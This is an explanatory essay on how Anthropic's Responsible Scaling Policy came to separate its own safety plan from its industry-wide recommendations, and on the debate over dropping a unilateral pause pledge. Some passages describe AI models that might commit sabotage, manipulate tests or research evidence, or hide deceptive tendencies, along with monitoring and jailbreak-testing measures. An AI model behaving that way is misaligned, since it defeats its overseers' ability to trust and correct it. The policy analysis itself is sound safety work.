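# Why AI developers separate their own safety plans from their recommendations for the whole industry

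## Two kinds of safety statement, and how one document came to hold both

Companies that build advanced AI publish two kinds of safety statement, "we will do X" and "every developer should do X". A company might write "we will keep criminals from stealing our models" and, a few pages later, "every developer should be able to stop the intelligence services of hostile states from stealing its models".

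Outsiders can hold the company to its "we will". If criminals do steal a model, anyone can compare the promise with what happened. Outsiders have a much harder time holding anyone to "every developer should", because the company's rivals never agreed to it and only a law or an agreement among developers could bind them. Critics can fairly ask little more than whether the company argues for the rule before lawmakers. However, the company is one of the developers it is writing about, so a reader who sees it recommend a safeguard to the whole industry may reasonably take the recommendation for a promise.

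A company plan is what a developer says it will do itself, whatever other developers do. Industry-wide recommendations are what it says all the leading developers should do, by agreement or by law, to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put both into its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. In February 2026 it separated them and gave up its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. People who worry about the same dangers disagree about whether this made Anthropic more honest or only loosened its commitments.

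### The ideas behind the policies

The dispute concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their policies deal with catastrophic risk, a term whose meaning has shifted. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) used it for large-scale devastation that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since July, gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples, with no figures. A disaster that kills five thousand people fits the 2023 definition but may well fall outside the newer one.

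A capability threshold is a specified level of ability at which a developer needs stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a threshold, and to wait if they are not.

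The founding proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), works through the case of bioweapons. It came from METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. If a model could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory steps, its developer would need restrictions and monitoring reliable enough to stop any user, inside or outside the company, from getting that help, and security strong enough to prevent theft of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The proposal says the developer should not deploy the model, even internally, without those restrictions and monitoring. If its security is too weak, it should lock down the weights as well as it can and not develop any more models with such abilities until its security is good enough.

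This form is appealing because people who disagree about the danger can sign the same promise. Someone who expects dangerous abilities next year thinks the promise will soon restrict developers, while someone who thinks the worry is overblown expects it not to. METR counted on this, provided the tests are accurate.

If-then commitments leave open whose risk a developer is supposed to control. Absolute risk is the risk that a developer's own systems pose, whatever others do. Marginal risk is the risk those systems add to what other developers' systems already pose. If a model without safeguards would help an attacker, and three rival models would give the same help, its absolute risk is high but its marginal risk is close to nothing. An attacker whom one company turns away can go to another. The gap between the two measures is smallest for a developer far ahead of everyone else and widens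 as rivals catch up. Anthropic now says that, before version 3.0, the RSP required it to keep absolute risk at an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same.

### From a proposal to common practice

METR published its proposal on 26 September 2023. Under the proposal, a developer would state which observed abilities would make further scaling unsafe, which protections it needed, how it would test, whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check. ("Scaling" here means making models more capable by any route, not only by making them bigger.) Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea with METR, and his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is the source for much of the inside history. He is not a neutral witness, because he joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0, and he had disclosed in 2023 that he was married to the company's president.

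Anthropic had issued version 1.0 on 19 September, a week before METR's post. Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Level 1 included chess programs. Level 2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave no useful help beyond what a search engine gives, and Anthropic placed Claude there. Level 3 covered models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. Anthropic did not define level 4 and above because it considered them too far off.

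The two kinds of statement were mixed from the start. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a short account for the British government, described the RSP as protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting", which is the language of a company plan. In the previous paragraph, Anthropic wrote that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. It also called its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

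Other developers followed quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* recounts that Britain asked the leading companies about their policies before the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework by mid-2024, and Meta published a framework in February 2025. In May 2024, at a later summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments, according to EA Crux Project's *Voluntary Industry Commitments*. Anthropic later summarized these as commitments to follow safety and security plans, and described the RSP as its own version. The signatories therefore shared a promise to have a plan, but each company wrote its own.

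Karnofsky says he and his collaborators had three purposes in mind for these policies. The first was to create a forcing function, a public goal or rule that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. A company that has publicly called a model of a certain ability unsafe without a certain safeguard will try hard to have the safeguard ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. The second was to provide a testbed for regulation. METR hoped that several developers would adopt policies within months, that outsiders would then compare and criticise those policies, and that lawmakers could eventually start from field-tested practices and hire experienced people. The third was to build a common understanding of risk by tying test results to specific ways a model could do harm.

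Karnofsky writes that a large voluntary pause was not among the core goals. That is hard to reconcile with the prominence Anthropic gave to pausing in 2023, and much of the later quarrel comes from this mismatch. The purposes also conflict. A forcing function works best with a target that staff can reach, but a model for regulation has to describe what would be enough to keep people safe, even if no single company can do it while its competitors keep going. The RSP used one list of thresholds and safeguards for both purposes. According to a later review of METR's post, filed under *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, nobody knew how to write such a policy so that it would predictably be neither far too aggressive nor very weak.

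### The 2023 debate on pausing

Critics noticed the ambiguity within weeks. That spring, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause on training the largest models, and in October people who took the risk seriously were arguing over whether to campaign for a pause or for scaling policies. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the RSP, supported the policies. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, so they should campaign to have that condition written into the policies. Under his plan, developers would commit first, and governments would then base hard regulation on those commitments. He used the same term for the commitments and the regulation, writing that companies should "put out RSPs" and governments should "enact mandatory RSPs for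 all AI labs".

Akash Wasil, a policy researcher, commented on the essay that this invited "motte-and-bailey dynamics", in which advocates make a bold claim and retreat to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim was that scaling policies could lead to safety, and the modest one was that a few voluntary promises are better than none. Wasil feared that policymakers would hear only the bold claim. He objected to how Anthropic and its allies presented the policies, but not to Anthropic's admission that it might have to break its own policy if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. He would have had more sympathy if the company and its allies had openly asked for a moratorium or a licensing regime and offered the policies as something useful in the meantime.

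Siméon Campos, who was working on AI standards in European and international bodies, made the most specific request. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he wanted the policies renamed "Voluntary Safety Commitments". He wanted each to open with a warning that it was no basis for public policy, and to point to another document describing sufficient measures for governments to enact. He also suggested that developers promise to follow those stronger measures if all other large developers did too and enforcement was reliable.

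Campos wanted two documents because he thought the RSP was too loose to serve as law. Version 1.0 called it "unlikely" that a level 3 model could survive on its own in the outside world, and Campos pointed out that it matters enormously whether "unlikely" means one chance in ten or one in a thousand. A company can use a word like that to govern itself, but a regulator would struggle to enforce it. He expected developers to lobby for the weak version and lawmakers to have trouble telling it from a strong one. A commenter beneath the essay thought the real disagreement was about how fast AI would move. Weak rules now make better ones easier to pass later if AI moves slowly enough for governments to keep revising them, but the first rules may be the only ones if it moves very fast. Neither side had evidence that could settle this in 2023.

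The proponents conceded a good deal. Christiano (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary policies are no substitute for regulation. Paul Christiano had supplied many of the ideas in METR's proposal, and he thought a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold. He also doubted the name, and thought it fair to complain that a private company causing a one per cent risk of extinction is not "responsible". Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're Not Ready* that the world would pause at once if it were up to him, but he saw scaling policies as a compromise that people with milder worries could accept. He expected regulation to end up stricter than anything companies impose on themselves.

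The first version of METR's text, which survives as *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Practices*, opened by calling the policies one of the most promising ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe. On 26 October METR revised the opening to say that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend the policies "as a substitute for regulation". Anthropic took a similar line after Bletchley, where its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had presented the RSP. It hoped the RSP would serve as a guide for other developers and a prototype for governments, though "crucially, not as an alternative to regulation". These statements made METR's and Anthropic's views clearer, but they did not create the second document Campos wanted, and the RSP remained both a promise and a prototype.

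Wasil wanted governments to take over the decision. In *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI*, Wasil (2023) predicted that a company would feel pressure to break its policy and continue development if it needed two years to learn how to control its system and feared that a competitor was two months behind. He preferred a worldwide cap on the computing power used for AI development or, failing that, a licensing agency with emergency powers.

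### February 2026

For more than two years Anthropic revised the RSP without dividing it. In the October 2024 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company called the policy a "public commitment" that it would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. A few lines later it wrote that such governance should be "exportable", meaning fit for others to adopt. Karnofsky has since said that people were too ready to read the policy as one Anthropic could not back out of, since the company had always kept the right to revise it and had included an escape clause that let it set commitments aside if less careful rivals pressed ahead. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Given the 2024 wording, it was understandable that readers took the policy for a promise.

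Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and puts its recommendations for the whole industry in a separate section. Anthropic's argument for the change was close to Wasil's. It said that if one developer pauses while others go on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, but that this had not yet happened. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise in anticipation of this pressure, before it had a model that required the choice.

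There are four competing views of the change. Karnofsky and Anthropic hold that a developer should separate the two kinds of statement, promising only what it can deliver alone and recommending the rest. Others hold that a developer should bind itself to everything it recommends, because it will persuade nobody to adopt a safeguard that it won't adopt itself. A third group wants developers to commit on condition that their rivals do too, as Campos suggested in 2023 and as Anthropic now does to a limited extent. Wasil argued that the law should settle the matter, because no company should decide how much catastrophic risk the public has to bear.

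## How the separation is written

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, makes the separation in a table that fills most of its first numbered section. The left column describes four capability thresholds. For each, the middle column gives "our plan as a company" and the right column gives "ambitious industry-wide recommendations".

Anthropic explains in a footnote that the middle column summarizes commitments it makes elsewhere in the policy and in related documents, and that the entries are not additional plans. To find out what the company has promised, readers therefore have to check each entry against its source, where the wording sometimes differs from the table's.

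Anthropic calls the recommendations in the right column the "north star" for planning its safeguards and for its public policy work, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix adds a few promises that depend on what rivals do. Anthropic also hopes to spread the recommendations by setting an example, working on unsolved technical problems and making the case for the recommendations to governments and industry groups.

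Nearly every recommendation is that a frontier developer "should make a strong argument" that some kind of catastrophe will not happen. Earlier versions of the RSP listed the controls that each AI Safety Level required. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models, because it cannot say in advance which tests will reveal a dangerous ability or which safeguards will be enough. It admits the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a strong argument. For now, each developer judges its own argument, but Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Governments could set this up through harmonised national rules, and standards bodies or auditors could do some of the work sooner.

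### The four thresholds

Several entries refer to ASL-3 protections, the safeguards that Anthropic already applies to its most capable models. These protections include classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways to talk a model out of its restrictions), and security controls against the theft of model weights.

| Threshold | Company plan | Industry-wide recommendation: a strong argument that... | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
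|---|---|---|---|
| **Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon:** models significantly help people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, through the product or stolen weights | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| **Novel chemical or biological weapons:** models can stand in for scarce world-class experts | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses; send policymakers proposals on the worst threats | even well-resourced attackers gain little; probably security near RAND SL4 | No forecast |
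| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** widely trusted models could plausibly commit sabotage | Describe the models, the monitoring and the level of risk in Risk Reports | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| **Automated research:** models replace or dramatically speed up top research teams | Security research, extensive logging, alignment assessments, stronger internal testing and externally reviewed Risk Reports | neither state-backed attackers, nor insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe | Expects only to "lead the industry" in risk-reducing practices |

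Most entries in the company plan are activities, while the recommendations are results that a developer should be able to demonstrate. Anthropic could carry out every activity on its list and still be unable to show the result it recommends. This difference is larger than the similar layout of the columns suggests, and it makes the plan much easier to fulfill than the recommendations.

Anthropic says it expects to meet its own recommendation for two of the thresholds, but it declines to guarantee this. It can't make the guarantee for known kinds of weapons because attackers keep adapting, or for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. This caution is reasonable, since a company does not control whether anyone will ever break its safeguards.

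The misalignment entry is unusual because the plan consists entirely of reporting. Anthropic will describe what its models can do, how they tend to behave, how it monitors them and how much risk remains. Under the recommendation, a developer may at first rely on the argument that its models are not capable enough for serious sabotage. Only later would it need to restrict their access, monitor them closely and provide evidence that they lack any tendency to deceive. In its current Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic sabotage to be "very low (though not negligible)". If it could no longer make that case, it would fall short of its recommendation and its own expectation, but it could still fulfil the plan by publishing an honest report of the problem.

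### Novel weapons: one row in full

The threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without advanced AI, such a team would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. A model crosses the threshold if it could take that specialist's place from the weapon's design through its use. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and the model's effect is judged against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

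If a model reaches this point, Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, covering the most likely routes to such a weapon. It will also identify the most worrying threats and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them early.

The recommendation is stricter. A frontier developer should make a strong argument that neither its product nor stolen weights will make attackers significantly more likely to cause this kind of harm. Anthropic thinks this would probably mean that even well-funded, well-staffed attackers could not reliably jailbreak, steal or tamper with the model. It puts the necessary security roughly at RAND SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the American research organisation RAND. SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by the most capable state attackers.

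The gap is widest on theft. Classifiers protect a model only while its developer runs it, and a thief who has the weights can run the model without them. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. It reasoned that the biological danger at that level came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That reasoning does not apply well to novel weapons, where the worry is a single capable team that might well try to steal a model. The wording "at least as strong as" ASL-3 leaves Anthropic free to do more, and its Roadmap includes a broad programme of security improvements due by July 2027. But the company plan does not commit Anthropic to SL4 for this threshold.

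Anthropic says the security a developer needs depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible system of rules, which helps to explain why it puts SL4 among the recommendations. If a powerful state or a rival developer joined such a system, other developers would have less need to defend against that state or developer. In the row on automated research, Anthropic says explicitly that members would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. A company acting alone faces every possible thief, so the same standard of safety is more expensive for it than for an industry under common rules.

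Anthropic has also changed the threshold itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) described models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, in May, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, but the model must be able to replace a scarce expert rather than merely help. The lower damage level makes the threshold easier to reach and the expert requirement probably makes it harder, so it is hard to tell whether a model will reach the new threshold sooner or later than the old one. Anthropic said it wanted to track the threat more closely, which is plausible.

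The Roadmap still uses the February wording, even though Anthropic updated its goals there on 19 October. As a result, the Roadmap and the RSP tie the plan for novel weapons to different descriptions of the danger. This may just be slow editing, but it could still matter if a model met only one description, because Anthropic would have to decide which description triggered the plan.

### A threshold that was hard to define

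Anthropic has had the most trouble with the threshold for automated research. It covers AI systems that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests for this only in AI research, partly because faster AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner.

Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI improves or how much researchers get done. In April, Anthropic specified the pace of improvement. The distinction matters because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

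The current definition can be met in either of two ways. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise predict, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend looks likely to speed up further.

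In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which together is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. Progress at double that rate would fit two such years into one, for an increase of roughly 81-fold (9 × 9). An 18-fold increase would be far short of doubling the rate.

In July Anthropic also said that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were making progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but other obstacles were keeping overall progress steady or slowing it. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is weak evidence of that. It concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". In November 2026 Anthropic announced that the threshold had been met, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

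For this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers argue that three groups are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first is outside attackers, including those backed by leading states, for whom the likely security standard is again near SL4. The second is insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. The third is the AI models themselves. By this stage, models may be doing much of the research behind the safety case, so Anthropic wants developers to consider carefully whether the models have manipulated the evidence.

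The company plan addresses the same dangers less directly. Anthropic will complete "moonshot" research projects on unusually strong security against outside attackers. To guard against insiders, it will aim for an "eyes on everything" state, keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It will also assess its models' alignment systematically and develop internal testing that finds jailbreaks better than its outside bounty hunters do. These measures should help, but a research project does not itself provide security strong enough to defeat a state, and records of what an insider did are useful mainly if someone acts on them in time.

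Anthropic revised the RSP four times between February and July 2026. It rewrote the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research and adjusted the rules on reporting and outside review, but it barely changed the company plan and the recommendations in the table. The gap between the plan and the recommendations was therefore the same in July as in February, although two of the four thresholds at which it begins to matter had changed.

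### What carries the company plan

The table only summarises the company plan, which depends on two kinds of document and a set of internal rules. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a published list of safety goals, most of them with target dates. Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says it will grade its progress openly. It wants the Roadmap to force progress on work that needs several departments to cooperate and may conflict with commercial priorities. The full version goes to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body separate from Anthropic's shareholders. The public version omits some details.

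In October 2026, Anthropic had five dated goals. By January 2027, it aimed to build a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help, and to establish the records needed for "eyes on everything". By July 2027, it aimed to achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. The other two goals were policy proposals, one on giving independent evaluators deeper access to AI companies and one on targeting the pace of AI development. Anthropic had retired its dated goal on alignment while it considered which goals would be most useful, but the RSP's table still includes systematic alignment assessments in the company plan.

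Risk Reports are due every three to six months. Each must cover all the models Anthropic has released and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already reported on. If Anthropic decides that an internal model poses such risks when no report is due, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Each Risk Report sets out the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

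These reports also connect the two sides of the table. In each one, Anthropic promises to discuss whether it believes it has crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it is meeting the corresponding recommendations, though it does not promise to follow them. It must also acknowledge significant absolute risks, even if it thinks its models add little to the risk rivals' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the Roadmap and the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

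The governance rules set out who makes these decisions and who can object. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve each Risk Report and then share it with the board and the LTBT. At least 200 employees must receive an unredacted copy. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

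The company plan is what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do, but the board can change any of it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as long as Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. Voluntary policies generally work this way. Outsiders are protected by being able to see each change and object to it.

### From "will" to "aspire"

The strongest verb in the RSP is "will". Anthropic uses it for publishing Risk Reports, maintaining ASL-3 protections, briefing the LTBT and protecting employees who report breaches. Outsiders, or at least employees, could find out if the company failed to do these things. For example, Anthropic would break its policy if it went seven months without publishing a Risk Report.

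"Expect" is weaker because it expresses a prediction. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations on known weapons and misalignment. If it fails to meet them, critics can fault its judgement, but it has not broken a promise. The RSP's basic account of the separation uses the same verb, describing Anthropic's company plans as "those which we expect to achieve regardless of what any other company does". This definition doesn't support reading a company plan as a guarantee.

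Anthropic uses "strive", "aim" and "work toward" to promise effort. It will strive to avoid weakening a Roadmap goal simply because it cannot meet that goal, and it will work toward regular outside review of its Risk Reports. Critics would find it difficult to show that Anthropic had broken such a promise, because outsiders cannot easily judge how hard it tried. "Aspire" is weaker still. Anthropic aspires to advance the industry-wide recommendations, and perhaps only campaigning against them would clearly contradict this.

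A strong verb can introduce a modest promise, so the verb alone doesn't always show how much a developer has committed to. In its Roadmap, Anthropic says it "will" publish either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to, so it can keep that promise without proposing anything. Similarly, it says it will either keep to the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or record and report noteworthy departures from them.

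In at least one place the table also states a commitment more firmly than its source does. The company plan for automated research begins "We will" and promises to "resource and complete" the moonshot security projects. But Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of past goals, says of one of the two projects, a trial of working under extreme security, that "It's possible that we will de-prioritize this project in favor of other work". The caveat mattered little in this case, because Anthropic reported in October that it had broadly achieved the goals for both projects. Still, the difference suggests that readers should check the Roadmap before relying on a "will" in the table. The archive is useful for this because Anthropic often says how confident it is. It was "highly confident" of finishing a report on data retention but had only "moderate confidence" in its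 plan to outdo its bounty hunters.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still used its strongest language for the central commitment from 2024, which limited how much risk the company would accept. That limit was more important than the firmest promises in version 3.4, which are to maintain particular safeguards, follow procedures and tell people what the company has found.

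In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He argued that the policy rests on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time and because so much depends on what counts as a strong argument. His description fits the Roadmap and the recommendations, but it is too sweeping for the rest of the policy, since a duty to publish a report by a certain date is a commitment even if the board could later repeal it. Mowshowitz himself named the regular Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the approval of major advances by senior people as the "soft" commitments that mattered most.

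### Google DeepMind's single list

Google DeepMind dealt with the same problem a year before Anthropic's rewrite, but without dividing its policy in two. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale to recommend a level of security for each dangerous ability: roughly level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of AI research teams. A third version followed in September 2025 and kept the RAND scale.

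Google DeepMind and Anthropic recommend similar security at the top of the scale, roughly SL4 for automated research. They differ in how they describe their own obligations. In the February 2025 text of its framework, Google DeepMind says that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole field adopts them, and that readers should treat these as recommendations to the industry collectively. It adds that its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures.

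Google DeepMind uses a single list both for its own safety plan and for its recommendations to the industry, and warns that it might not follow the list if other developers don't. The list sets stricter requirements for Google DeepMind than Anthropic's plan sets for Anthropic, at least on security for automated research, but it does not specify which safeguards would remain if competitors did less. Anthropic's table does list the safeguards that would remain, but for novel weapons and automated research they fall well short of what Anthropic thinks would keep people safe.

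## The view that the two should be separated

Karnofsky began pushing Anthropic to change its policy in February 2025, a year before it did. He thought the old policy had design flaws that were distorting the company's safety work every day. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he denies that Anthropic changed the policy because its current models had become very dangerous, or because it had only just lost hope of strong regulation.

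In his account, Anthropic was using one set of thresholds and safeguards to tell the world what would make AI safe, to help the public judge its models, and to push its own staff to get safeguards ready in time. It now uses the industry-wide recommendations to describe what would make AI safe, the Risk Reports to inform the public, and the Roadmap to push its staff.

Anthropic and Karnofsky give four main reasons for separating a company's own safety plans from its recommendations for the industry, and for dropping the promise to pause. A company that stops alone may let less careful rivals set the pace. If a company has to stop once it admits that a model is dangerous, it has a reason not to admit it. Staff work best towards goals they can reach. And regulators should hear plainly that companies won't do the whole job alone.

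### The collective action argument

The danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so a careful company that stops while others carry on may make the world less safe. In Anthropic's view, a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace, and responsible developers could lose "their ability to do safety research". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that he saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor, which also quoted the remark in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators.

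An even shorter version of the argument is "you can't do safety from second place". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Nathan Calvin included this remark in a list of his complaints about the company.

Karnofsky expects that a pause by Anthropic alone would motivate other developers and probably help them raise money and recruit. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity rather than a warning, though he declines to name them. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

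One objection is that a pause might frighten governments into acting, since lawmakers might take the danger more seriously if a company gave up revenue because it thought its own product was too dangerous than if it merely published a report. Karnofsky thinks people would mostly see the pause as crying wolf if the company had promised to stop as soon as it could not rule out danger. The company would have to stop at the start of what he calls the "grey zone", in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but can't make a convincing case that it is high either, so it would have little evidence to show anyone else.

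The evidence for the grey zone comes from biology. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue confidently that its models gave little help to someone making a biological weapon. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic says its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, but that passing them does not show a novice could make a weapon. To find out more, it supported a large laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Nine months after Anthropic activated the protections, Karnofsky still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

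This is good evidence that a developer can be stuck in the grey zone for a long time, at least with biological weapons. It is weaker evidence about how governments would react to a pause, because Anthropic had never tried one. GovAI is more hopeful than Karnofsky. It thinks a pause would have been a credible signal that could have spurred action, and that a Risk Report in which the developer admitted to unacceptable risk but defended releasing the model would not get the same reaction. Karnofsky replies that the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw, so a company that had fallen behind would have less influence when it asked for a general slowdown. Both views are guesses about politics, and the events of autumn 2026 only partly test them.

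Karnofsky thinks some circumstances would call for Anthropic to pause alone, and he has written a private document about them. Under its current policy, the company would "strongly consider" a pause even in situations where it has not promised one. He objects to promising a pause in advance. Whether it would help depends on the politics of the moment and on who would find the evidence convincing, and he has very little confidence that anyone could write those conditions into a rule.

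### A test with invented numbers

A lone pause can do harm if it leads rivals to add more risk than the pause removes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developer A, a careful company, adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and that each of its two rivals adds 2 points, for a total of about 4.5. If A pauses and its own contribution falls to zero, the rivals' 4 points remain, so the pause increases the overall risk only if it causes their contribution to rise by more than 0.5 points.

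The pause has therefore made the world safer unless it has raised the rivals' combined risk from 4 points to more than 4.5, an increase of more than 12.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 4).

If the pause also creates a 10 per cent chance of a law that halves the rivals' risk, their risk falls on average by 5 per cent, from 4 points to 3.8. The rivals' risk would then have to rise by about 18 per cent for the total to get back to 4.5 (4.5 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 1.18). But if Karnofsky is right that a pause could discourage regulation, the break-even point would fall instead of rising. The table gives the break-even point for these cases and for two others in which A is more or less careful.

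| Invented case | A's pause does harm if the rivals' risk rises by more than... |
|---|---|
| A adds 0.5 points, its two rivals 2 points each | 12.5 per cent |
| The same, and the pause adds a 10 per cent chance of a law that halves the rivals' risk | about 18 per cent |
| The same law had a 10 per cent chance anyway, and the pause cuts this to 5 per cent | about 10 per cent |
| A is as careless as its rivals and adds 2 points, with no effect on the law | 50 per cent |
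| A is extremely careful and adds 0.1 points, with no effect on the law | 2.5 per cent |

The argument works only if A's pause makes its rivals more dangerous, for example by sending them A's customers and researchers, pushing them to hurry, or ending safety research at A that they would have used. If rivals ignored the pause and carried on as before, the total would still fall by A's half point.

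The last two rows show that the safer a developer is, the less risk it removes by stopping, and the less its rivals have to speed up before the pause does harm. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest for a company that is much safer than its competitors. But a company that wrongly believes it is much safer could use the same argument to justify continuing when it should stop.

The collective action argument is more convincing for misuse than for misalignment, unless the pause makes rivals hurry. With weapons, if every would-be attacker whom A turned away got equally good help from a rival, the rivals' risk would rise by the 0.5 points that A had removed, and the pause would achieve nothing. When the danger is that A's own models will sabotage its work, the risk doesn't shift to rivals in this way. A model that A never builds can't do any harm, although a rival's model still might.

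The answer also depends on how long the pause lasts. A company that stopped for six weeks to fix its classifiers would probably lose few customers or researchers. Karnofsky has in mind a pause that could last years, because he thinks it could take that long to secure a model against the strongest states.

The whole argument depends on how much more dangerous rivals would become, but neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky estimates this. GovAI, which accepts that the collective action problem is real, doesn't estimate it either. Anthropic says only that a lone pause "could result in a world that is less safe". That possibility is a reasonable ground for refusing to promise a pause under all circumstances, but it doesn't show that any particular pause would be a mistake.

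### What a company is willing to admit

The second argument concerns honesty inside the company. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to have much stronger safeguards in place for any model that could either substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons or dramatically accelerate AI research. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic could have those safeguards ready in time. If the company had declared that a model had either capability, it would have had to pause or slow down.

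He describes the result as "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", with similar pressure to say the safeguards were on track. Declaring otherwise would have been extremely damaging for the company, and he thought the public would have gained little from it. He does not believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky's testimony is hard to weigh. He is describing what he saw, and he had little to gain by admitting that commercial pressure affected risk assessment at his own employer. But he is also defending a change that he led, and he gives no example of an incorrect finding. His testimony is much stronger evidence that the pressure existed than that it affected the results.

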